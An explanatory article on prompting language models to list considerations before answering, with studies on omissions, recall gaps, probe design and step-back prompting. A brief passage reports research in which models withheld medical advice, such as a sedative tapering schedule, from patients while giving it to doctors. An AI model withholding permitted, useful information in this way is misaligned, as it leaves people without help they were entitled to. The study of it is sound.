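# Making a language model list considerations before it answers

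## What a considerations-first pipeline is

A considerations-first pipeline is a procedure for getting more complete answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model first lists considerations, which are facts, principles, preconditions, risks or open questions that bear on what the right answer is. In some versions it then selects among them before answering. Models often leave out points that they can state when asked directly, and the procedure is meant to correct this.

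### The car-wash question

The best-known example of the fault appeared on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. According to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a user who wanted to wash a car asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. The distance, the only number in the question, would decide most choices between walking and driving, but it is irrelevant here.

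In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to many more models through Opper, a company that offers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Over ten runs each, five models chose driving every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. The wrong answers mostly cited fuel savings. One raw answer that Opper published recommended walking because it would let the owner "easily transport your car to the wash". When the firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, 71.5% chose driving.

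In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay of IBM blames wrong answers on small models and on models with "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering) switched off. Wunderlich's figures only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right in only two.

The question has since lost much of its value as a test. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, says in the same article that models have learned it from the web, although in a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving. New questions with the same structure are more informative. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 142 everyday scenarios, each with an unstated constraint that overrules an obvious cue. Average accuracy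 was 84.2%, but it fell to 61.5% in scenarios where some object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these.

### Why this is not ignorance about cars

Jo ran the question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance set at 100 metres, and got "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model switched to driving in 19 of the 20 runs. Jo repeated the test with an instruction to act as an expert adviser, and the model again answered wrongly in all 20 runs, then corrected itself in all 20 after the follow-up question. The test covered only one model and one question, and the follow-up strongly hints at the right answer. Jo concedes that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better check.

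Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) offer wider evidence in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tested 12 models on 1,145 items. Each item depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and hides it under numbers that invite calculation. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of items, but this is not an everyday success rate, because the researchers selected items that made models fail. They then asked four of the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, and more than 90% of the failures they re-tested became correct answers. However, they re-tested only failures in which the model had mentioned the problem and gone ahead anyway, so the result is weak evidence about answers that never mention it.

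An experiment by Li and colleagues gives more telling evidence about the silent failures. They measured the probabilities that seven downloadable models gave to "walk" and "drive", varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and comparing the car wash with a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. The car wash shifted every model towards driving, by an average of at least 2.0 log-odds, and a shift of 2.0 cuts the odds of "walk" about sevenfold. Six of the seven still favoured walking at short range, because the need for the car affected their output less than the short distance did. They switched to driving only at distances somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

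### How common omissions are in medical answers

In medicine, where an omission can cause real harm, researchers have counted omissions separately from errors. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and cut each one off at points where a doctor had to make a decision. This gave 941 cases with 17,688 patient-specific criteria. For the criteria on decisions, evidence and the patient's current state, an automated grader recorded whether each answer met the criterion, contradicted it or failed to address it.

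Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 7.1% omissions and 7.4% errors. Omission rates ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had an error rate of 3.7%, to 42.5%. The imbalance was greatest in the work-up, when a doctor orders the initial examinations. The models omitted 33.4% of the decisions required at this stage and got 0.3% wrong. They often proposed the biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, or the hearing and dental checks that should precede treatment.

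Staging, which classifies a tumour by how far it has spread, showed the opposite pattern, with 48.2% of decisions wrong and only 3.1% missing. Zhang and colleagues doubt that more exhaustive answer formats would help with staging, since the models attempted the classification but misapplied its rules.

Their study also suggests that many omissions have little to do with missing knowledge. The researchers changed only the request, keeping the records and criteria fixed. A broad request for the patient's status and the next step lowered the decision score in all 30 models, by a median of about 10 points out of 100, compared with a request that named the task. Spelling out the expected components raised the score in 28 models, by a median of about 2 points, but this longer request also reduced faithfulness to the patient's record in 28 models. Because the researchers curated the cases, none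 of these rates estimates how often omissions occur in ordinary practice.

General consultations show a similar pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and four clinical tools on 100 cases based on real questions from physicians to specialists, and on 1,000 variants. The systems gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, though that share may be somewhat too high because the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

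Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, had people annotate Llama 3.3's answers to 2,075 constructed mental health inquiries. The annotators found omissions in 13.2% of answers and false or invented content in 6.5%. For inquiries about crisis and suicidality, the figures were 36.2% and 4.3%.

Some omissions happen because the model withholds information it has. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a model that gave a psychiatrist a schedule for tapering off a sedative but refused to give one to a patient. Listing considerations first would not obviously prevent this.

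### Elicit, select, answer

The pipeline has three steps: elicit, select, and answer. In the elicit step, the model lists considerations without answering. In the select step, which simpler versions skip, it cuts the list down to the points that should shape the answer. In the answer step, it writes the reply using those points. The pipeline is a type of scaffold, a prompt or sequence of model calls that imposes steps on a model without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

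Moving a fridge will serve as an illustration. The elicit prompt could read:

> Someone asks: "I'm moving house on Saturday. My fridge fits in my estate car if I lay it on its side. Should I do that, or pay £70 for a van?"
>
> Do not answer yet. Write down what the person is trying to achieve and what must be true for that to happen. Then add any facts, risks or open questions that bear on the right answer. Put one point on each line and do not recommend either option.

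Suppose the model returns six points. A second call presents them for selection:

> Someone asks: "I'm moving house on Saturday. My fridge fits in my estate car if I lay it on its side. Should I do that, or pay £70 for a van?"
>
> Points that may matter:
> 1. The fridge has to work after the move.
> 2. If the fridge lies on its side, oil can run out of the compressor into the cooling pipes, so the fridge must then stand upright for some hours before anyone switches it on.
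> 3. Lifting a fridge into a car takes two people.
> 4. A van burns more fuel than a car.
> 5. The other furniture may need a van anyway.
> 6. Some estate cars have roof rails.
>
> Keep a point only if leaving it out could change the advice or cause the person harm or expense. Return the points you keep, most important first. Do not answer the question.

If points 2, 5, 3 and 1 survive, the last prompt is:

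> Someone asks: "I'm moving house on Saturday. My fridge fits in my estate car if I lay it on its side. Should I do that, or pay £70 for a van?"
>
> Your answer must deal with each of these points:
> - If the fridge lies on its side, oil can run out of the compressor into the cooling pipes, so the fridge must then stand upright for some hours before anyone switches it on.
> - The other furniture may need a van anyway.
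> - Lifting a fridge into a car takes two people.
> - The fridge has to work after the move.
>
> Recommend one option in under 120 words. If the advice depends on something the person hasn't told you, say so.

The four entries in that last prompt are must-say points, which are listed considerations that the final answer has to contain. Coverage is the share of relevant considerations that an answer contains. A direct answer that compared £70 with a free trip in the car could be sensible about money but have coverage close to zero.

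The steps also fit into a single prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) includes a ten-line version in which the model states the situation, task, action and result, in that order. A single prompt is cheaper to run, but nobody can inspect or trim the list before the model answers.

### Why the list has to come first

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a question *x* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is

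p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A language model predicts each token from only the tokens before it. When it answers a prompt *x* directly, it samples the answer *a* from p(a | x). In the pipeline, it first writes a list of considerations *c*, then samples the answer from p(a | x, c). The same weights produce the list and the answer, and the list adds no outside information, but a precondition that had only a faint influence on the direct answer is now written out in its own sentence.

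In Jo's runs on the car-wash question, the model answered "drive" when the stated task was to move the car and "walk" when it was to move the owner. A bad list can therefore mislead the model as much as a good one helps it. Order matters just as much. Jo reports an output that began with "Walk" and only afterwards explained, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash.

Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, makes use of the same dependence on earlier text. A plain chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to think step by step but doesn't specify what to write. The steps can then all be about distance: fifty metres takes less than a minute to walk, starting the engine takes longer, so walk. Each step is true, but the chain misses that the car has to get there too. A considerations-first prompt tells the model to list specific things (the goal,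 its preconditions, the risks) before recommending anything. The two overlap in practice, since a long chain of thought may well include preconditions that the prompt didn't ask for.

### From prompts to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, into the prompt. That same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with an instruction to think step by step. Self-consistency and tree of thoughts followed in 2023. The first samples several chains of thought and takes the most frequent answer, and the second explores several branches of reasoning and evaluates them before choosing one.

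Other methods from those years prescribed what the model should write, and they are closer precursors to the pipeline. In self-ask (2022), the model asks and answers its own follow-up questions before giving a final answer. In step-back prompting (2023), it first states the general principle or broader question behind the question it was given.

Developers have since moved much of the reasoning out of the prompt and into training. Wu and colleagues single out two techniques in their short history of the field. Group relative policy optimization, published in 2024, is a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model produces several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Distillation transfers abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one.

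Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), write a long chain of thought by default. For problems with checkable solutions, the reward usually depends on the final answer, and the training doesn't specify which considerations the reasoning must contain.

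## Telling unknown points from unrecalled ones

Whether a listing step can help depends on why a point is missing. In the fridge example, suppose a plain answer recommends the estate car without mentioning that the fridge must then stand upright for some hours. The model may never have learned this, or it may have learned it but not recalled it when asked about money and boot space. It may have recalled the point but left it out, to keep the answer short or to suit what the user supposedly wanted. Or it may have considered the problem but given more weight to the £70 saving.

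A tester can often tell these causes apart by asking about the point directly and by reading the model's list.

| Why the point is missing | Answer to a direct question | Model's list | What a listing step can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Wrong | Point absent, or something false in its place | Nothing, unless the model can work the point out from other facts |
| Stored but not recalled | Usually right | Point often present | Repair the omission |
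| Recalled but cut | Right | Point usually present | Help, if the final prompt requires the point |
| Noticed but outweighed | Right | Point present | Little, because the model had already taken the point into account |

The signs are not always this clear. For example, a model that withholds advice from a patient may also leave that advice off its list.

### Measuring the recall gap

The measurement starts from a list of relevant points, which experts draw up for each question in advance. It needs three shares of that list:

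- U is coverage in plain answers.
- K is the share that the model knows under direct probing, when a tester asks about each point separately.
- L is coverage in the pipeline's answers.

Two quantities follow:

recall gap = K − U

gap closure = (L − U) / (K − U)

Suppose the experts list 20 points. The plain answer raises 11 of them, the model gets 17 right when probed, and the answer after listing contains 14. Then U is 0.55, K is 0.85 and L is 0.70. The recall gap is 6 points out of 20, or 0.30. The pipeline recovered 3 of those 6 points, so gap closure is 3/6, or 0.5. The three points that the model got wrong don't lower gap closure.

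The model's list shows at which step the three known points that are still missing were lost. If two are on the list but not in the answer, the model dropped them when it wrote the answer, and a stricter final prompt might get them included. If one is not on the list, the elicit prompt needs improving.

The name "recall gap" is slightly too narrow, because K − U counts every known point missing from the plain answer, including points the model recalled and then cut. K − U is therefore an upper limit on failed recall.

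Gap closure can also hide losses. The 14 points might be the original 11 plus 3 new ones, or 9 of the original plus 5 new ones. Closure is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the pipeline dropped two points that the plain answer contained. Closure can fall below 0 if the list narrows the answer, and it can exceed 1 if the pipeline produces points that the probes missed.

The ratio is unstable when the gap is small. Suppose the pipeline recovers the only missing point on one question and 3 of 9 on another. Closure is 1 on the first and 0.33 on the second, which averages to 0.67, although the pipeline recovered only 4 of the 10 missing points. Dividing the total points recovered by the total missing across all questions avoids this. Plain answers also vary from run to run, so U and L should both be averages over the same number of runs.

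### Why probes need false items

K is the easiest of the three shares to get wrong. The question "Does a fridge have to stand upright after lying on its side?" contains the point it is meant to test. A model that agreed with everything would get K = 1. The remedy is to mix in false items, such as "Does a fridge lose its coolant when it lies on its side?" (It doesn't, because the coolant is in a sealed circuit.)

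The false items also allow a rough correction. Suppose the model accepts every true point it knows, and accepts a true point it doesn't know as often as it accepts a false one. If *h* is the share of true points it accepts and *f* the share of false ones, then

h = K + (1 − K) · f, which gives K = (h − f) / (1 − f).

If the model in the example accepted 17 of the 20 true points but also 8 of 20 false ones, then *h* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.40. K falls to 0.75, or 15 of the 20 points. The recall gap shrinks from 6 points to 4, and gap closure rises from 3/6 to 3/4. An inflated K therefore exaggerates the recall problem and makes the pipeline look less effective than it is.

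The correction makes a large difference to the results in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Su and Cardie gave ten models, most of them now old, 1,000 factual questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or unambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When simply asked the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4o did so on 0.5%. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, GPT-4o flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous ones.

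Going by those two figures, the recall gap is about 80 percentage points. But GPT-4o also flagged 61.9% of the unambiguous questions, and its corrected K is about 48%. GPT-4.1 flagged fewer questions of both kinds, 75.5% of the ambiguous ones and 51.8% of the unambiguous ones, and its corrected K is about 49%. GPT-4 flagged few questions of either kind, 15.0% of the ambiguous ones and 5.9% of the unambiguous ones.

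A gap remains after the correction, but the study may overstate it. The behavioural test counted clarifying questions, so an answer that covered several readings without asking one would not count as raising the ambiguity.

False items should also resemble the true ones. Su and Cardie used versions of the ambiguous questions rewritten to have one clear meaning, and GPT-4o still flagged about 65% of them as ambiguous. False items on unrelated topics might not have revealed how readily it does this.

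A small hint can lead a model to the right answer even if the model didn't know it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the responses of 16 open models with the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. Some of those corrections may have been guesses, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

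To separate knowledge from guessing, the researchers also tried false starts of the same type, such as "L" for London, that the model had considered about as likely as the right one. They used questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. The four models in this test changed 60% to 83% of their answers after the right start and 63% to 89% after the false one, so a changed answer was weak evidence that the model knew the right one. The evidence of knowledge came from the models' confidence, which was higher after the right start than after the false one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

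Leading questions can push models towards "no" as well as towards agreement, so a yes/no probe can make K too low or too high. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts with two options, such as "valid" or "void", and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models then chose the answer equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often. When Braun asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, four of the five still leaned towards "no", even though "no" now meant agreement. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

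A neutral question with two options is safer, such as "After lying on its side, should a fridge stand upright for some hours, or can its owner switch it on at once?" The tester should swap the order of the options in half the runs. An open question, such as "What should someone do with a fridge after moving it on its side?", reveals less about the answer, but it needs a grader.

Adding a sentence to a question can also affect the answer regardless of what the sentence says. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) controlled for this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* by adding either the hidden constraint or a neutral sentence of similar length to questions like the car-wash one. For Llama 4, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than the neutral sentence did. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was only 2.1 points.

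### How much models store but fail to recall

A model can fail even a neutral, direct question about a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish facts a model lacks from those it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and prepared ten questions about each.

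To check whether a model has stored a fact, researchers show it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the key name or date. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the missing part. They turn reasoning off so that the model can't work out the answer in writing. They sample eight responses per task and calculate the share that are correct, ignoring the few that a grader can't call right or wrong. They count the fact as stored if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one task.

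Knowing a fact requires more. Without the passage, the model has to score above 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two follow the order of the source (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The researchers run these questions with reasoning off and on, which sorts the facts into five groups:

- The model has not stored the fact and doesn't know it.
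- The model has stored the fact but doesn't know it, even with reasoning.
- The model has stored the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- The model has stored the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- The model knows the fact with reasoning, although the test found no sign that it had stored it.

Among the 13 models tested, the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. For the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models access existing knowledge, especially since the facts are simple enough that there is little to deduce.

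A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes one task, but it must answer four questions correctly to count as knowing it. This difference widens the measured gap between stored and known facts, but it can't explain all of it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on questions in the original order and 74% on reversed ones, so a sizeable gap remained even in the easier direction. Changes in phrasing made no significant difference.

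Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall stored facts more often when the facts were rare. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reasoning raised these recall rates by 11.3 percentage points for the popular pages and 20.1 for the obscure ones. If the same holds for practical advice, a listing step should help most with points that are correct but seldom come up.

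These results also complicate K. If a model can complete a fact in its original passage but can't give it in reply to a question, the fact is stored, yet a direct probe would count it as unknown. *From Storage to Access* (2026) makes the general point that a model's plain output gives only a lower bound on what it has stored.

 A tester should therefore allow reasoning during the probes if the pipeline allows it, or closure may come out above 1.

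The format of the probe matters for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than the others when models could pick from several options, but most models did worse on them when they had to produce the answer. Sok and colleagues saw something similar when they had Llama 3.1 8B try different first characters for its answer. The model usually continued its own preferred start more confidently than the right one. A probe with options measures recognition, but a listing step requires the model to produce the point, so such a probe may overestimate what listing can produce.

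Many facts are absent from language models, especially smaller ones. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B on a large bank of obscure facts. Reasoning raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English, while 78.9% and 75.2% stayed unknown. With the larger gpt-oss-120B, increasing reasoning from 73 to 1,420 tokens per question added 4.6 percentage points in Arabic. At every level of reasoning effort, at least 99.1% of the tokens this model used on unknown facts led to a wrong answer. Such facts have to come from a search or a reference document.

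Training can improve access too: *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that makes rare correct answers reliable without adding new facts.

### Why writing related points helps

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer questions that have no steps to work through. They used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question in two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in one case nearly doubling it. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones, although few questions had that label.

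One possible explanation is that the extra tokens, whatever they contain, give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

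Filler never matched real reasoning across repeated samples, so the content must matter as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning across repeated samples and clearly beat meaningless text of similar length.

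In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

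Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, the idea that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. It is the best available explanation of how a list of considerations could bring out a point that the question alone doesn't. The experiment resembles the pipeline in that one run produces the facts and another uses them. But the facts came from the model's own reasoning, not from a prompt asking for a list, and the questions had short factual answers. It is unclear whether priming works as well for advice, where nobody has asked about the missing point. The filler result also means that a fair test of a listing prompt should compare it with irrelevant text of the same length.

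### When a recalled fact is false

The same mechanism can spread errors, because the model relies on facts it wrote itself. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

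Part of this difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

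The effect within a question is thus much smaller than the effect across all questions, where traces with a false fact succeeded 64% as often as clean ones on SimpleQA-Verified and 45% as often on EntityQuestions. If the fitted lines pass near zero, traces with a false fact succeeded about 85% as often as clean ones on the same question. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because a trace that goes wrong at the start may produce both.

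Checking the facts still seems worthwhile. In a simulation, keeping only the traces that mentioned facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. The select step of a pipeline is the natural place for such a check, but the model may not recognise its own errors, and the researchers' checker had access to the web.

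### Facts that are already in the prompt

Sometimes a model misses a fact that is in its input. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use detailed records to choose the right drugs for hospital patients. The paper uses the term "oversight error" for when a model ignores something stated in the record. For example, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a documented allergy to heparin, a closely related drug.

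The researchers collected 137 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list. They reran each question with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt. In 117 cases (85.4%), the model no longer chose any drug on the list. The rates were similar for the two models (59 of 70 cases and 58 of 67). The models could evidently use the allergy information but had failed to pick it out of a long record.

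This result is promising for listing, since a list of considerations would also put the allergy close to the answer. But the researchers chose which fact to repeat, whereas the model in a pipeline has to find it alone. The repetition was also a hint that allergies mattered. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with repeating another part of the record in the same place, which would show how much of the improvement came from the allergy list itself. "Fixed" means only that the model avoided the listed drugs, and its other choices may still have been wrong.

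Their other category, reasoning errors, calls for a different kind of list. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient with high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. The list would have to include what the creatinine value implies for the choice of drug, not just the value itself.

### Points that the model withholds or outweighs

A direct probe, such as asking a patient's question as a doctor, can also reveal knowledge that a model left out of its answer to the patient. Gringras gave five models matched medical cases, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. For advice likely to conflict with safety training, such as the sedative schedule, the models covered 68.9% of the required actions for patients and 82.0% for doctors. For other advice, the figures were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%.

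Such a comparison can't separate withholding from ignorance if the model does badly on both versions of a question. Llama 4 covered only 54.8% of the conflicting actions even for doctors. The paired questions also differed in wording and in some clinical details. The size of the gap depended heavily on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the largest gap when it graded its own answers, but almost none when Gemini 3 Flash graded them.

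*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a user's stored preference for short answers can also make a model leave out information that a decision depends on.

Points that a model notices but gives too little weight are harder to detect, because the evidence may lie in its internal activity. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested two open models for such evidence, using 100 scenarios like the car-wash question. They paired each scenario with a version in which the hidden constraint no longer applied. Using only the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, a simple classifier told the two versions apart with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The models' internal states therefore differed between the versions, although the classifier may have relied on wording as well as on the constraint.

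The researchers then tested whether this information could change the answer. They ran each model on a prompt that stated the constraint openly, copied its internal state, and inserted that state into a run on the original prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log-odds changed by −0.07, almost nothing, even though the classifier had found the constraint there too.

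Writing the constraint down may not be enough for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, because the difficulty lies in how the model weighs the constraint against the obvious cue. Across ten other models, prompts that asked for preconditions barely improved accuracy on such questions.

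## Asking for the governing principle first

When an answer depends on one general rule, the elicit step can be limited to that rule. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) named this method step-back prompting. The model first answers a more general question than the user's, then uses the result to answer the original question.

### How step-back prompting works

One of the physics problems in the study asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. A first prompt in this style could read:

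> Here is a physics problem: "The temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume becomes eight times as large. What happens to the pressure?"
>
> Do not solve the problem. State the law that governs it and explain each symbol.

A good reply is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The second prompt repeats the problem, adds the law and tells the model to work from it. If P₁ is the old pressure and P₂ the new one, then

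P₂ = nR(2T) / (8V) = P₁ / 4.

For science problems, the step-back question is always which principles the problem involves. For factual questions, the model writes a new step-back question each time. For example, one question asks which school the botanist Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. Few texts are likely to mention those months, so the step-back question is about Leopold's education history instead. That history includes a doctorate from Yale in 1955, so the answer is Yale. The same step-back question would work for any other period of Leopold's education.

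For factual questions, Zheng and colleagues combined the method with retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The program searched with both the original question and the step-back question, and the final prompt included the passages from both searches.

The prompts also included worked examples to show the model what a principle or a step-back question looks like. Using more than one example didn't raise accuracy.

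### The 2023 results

Zheng and colleagues tested three models of the time, without retrieval, on high-school physics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The figures are average accuracy over five runs, and "step by step" is a plain chain-of-thought prompt without examples.

| Model | Subject | Direct question | Step by step | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
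| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama2-70B | Physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B | Chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

Step-back prompting clearly helped PaLM-2L, a Google model. For GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, it beat plain chain of thought by only 1.6 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry. That is two or three more correct answers out of 151 in physics and less than one out of 203 in chemistry. Scores varied by more than a point between runs, so GPT-4 may not have benefited from the principle. For Llama2-70B in chemistry, a chain-of-thought prompt with one worked example scored 68.1%, higher than step-back prompting.

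On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, PaLM-2L scored 84.3% with step-back prompting and 84.4% with plain chain of thought. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles behind these problems, such as addition and subtraction, are too simple to need stating.

The study's largest gain came on TimeQA, a set of questions about particular dates or periods. The table below gives PaLM-2L's accuracy on TimeQA and three other sets of factual questions. SituatedQA's questions are about facts as of a certain date, MuSiQue's require linking several facts, and StrategyQA's are yes/no questions that need unstated background knowledge.

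| Method | TimeQA | SituatedQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.5% | 54.3% | 35.5% | 82.8% |
| Retrieval | 57.4% | 59.3% | 39.6% | 84.2% |
| Step-back | 66.0% | 57.5% | 42.6% | 82.7% |
| Step-back and retrieval | 68.7% | 61.0% | 42.8% | 86.4% |

On TimeQA, accuracy rose by 27.2 points, of which ordinary retrieval accounts for 15.9 and step-back prompting for 11.3. The gain from step-back prompting was larger on the half of TimeQA labelled hard, where accuracy rose from 46.8% with retrieval alone to 62.3%, than on the easy half, where it rose from 67.8% to 75.2%. A broad question probably makes a better search query. For instance, a search for all of the actress Anna Karina's spouses is more likely to find a useful page than a search for her spouse from 1968 to 1974.

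It is unclear whether the row labelled "step-back" used retrieval. The label suggests that it didn't, but Zheng and colleagues describe using the step-back question to search for facts in all four tests. They may have left out only the passages found with the original question, so the 66.0% on TimeQA is poor evidence that the model recalled more from memory. On StrategyQA, the same row shows no gain over a direct question, and accuracy rose only when the researchers added ordinary retrieval.

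### Whether the principle repaired recall

A higher score doesn't show that the model had failed to recall the principle. Zheng and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right, so their data can't be used to calculate a recall gap or gap closure. Their analysis of PaLM-2L's errors in physics is more informative.

"Take a Step Back" reports that step-back prompting corrected 20.5% of errors and introduced 11.9%. These figures make more sense as shares of all 151 questions, although the wording suggests shares of the wrong answers. If the method had fixed 20.5% of the wrong answers and made 11.9% of the right ones wrong, accuracy would have fallen slightly. As shares of all questions, the figures mean that 31 answers were corrected and 18 became wrong. That is a net gain of 13 answers, or 8.6 points, which is close to the average gain of 6.8.

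On that reading, the method corrected about three in five of the wrong answers but made nearly one in five of the right ones wrong. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because answers vary between runs.

More than 90% of the remaining errors arose after the model had stated its principles. In one case, an astronaut who weighs 800 newtons on Earth lands on a planet with twice Earth's mass and twice its radius. The model correctly wrote that gravity is proportional to mass divided by the radius squared, which gives a weight of 400 newtons, but then miscalculated and answered 800.

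Missing principles were rarer. One question asked how charges of +5e and −6e could be distributed between two spheres after they touch, where e is the smallest unit of charge an object can carry. The model listed the conservation of charge but not the rule that charge comes in whole multiples of e, so it accepted +1.5e and −2.5e as possible. A considerations-first pipeline is meant to prevent this kind of omission, which happened here in the elicit step.

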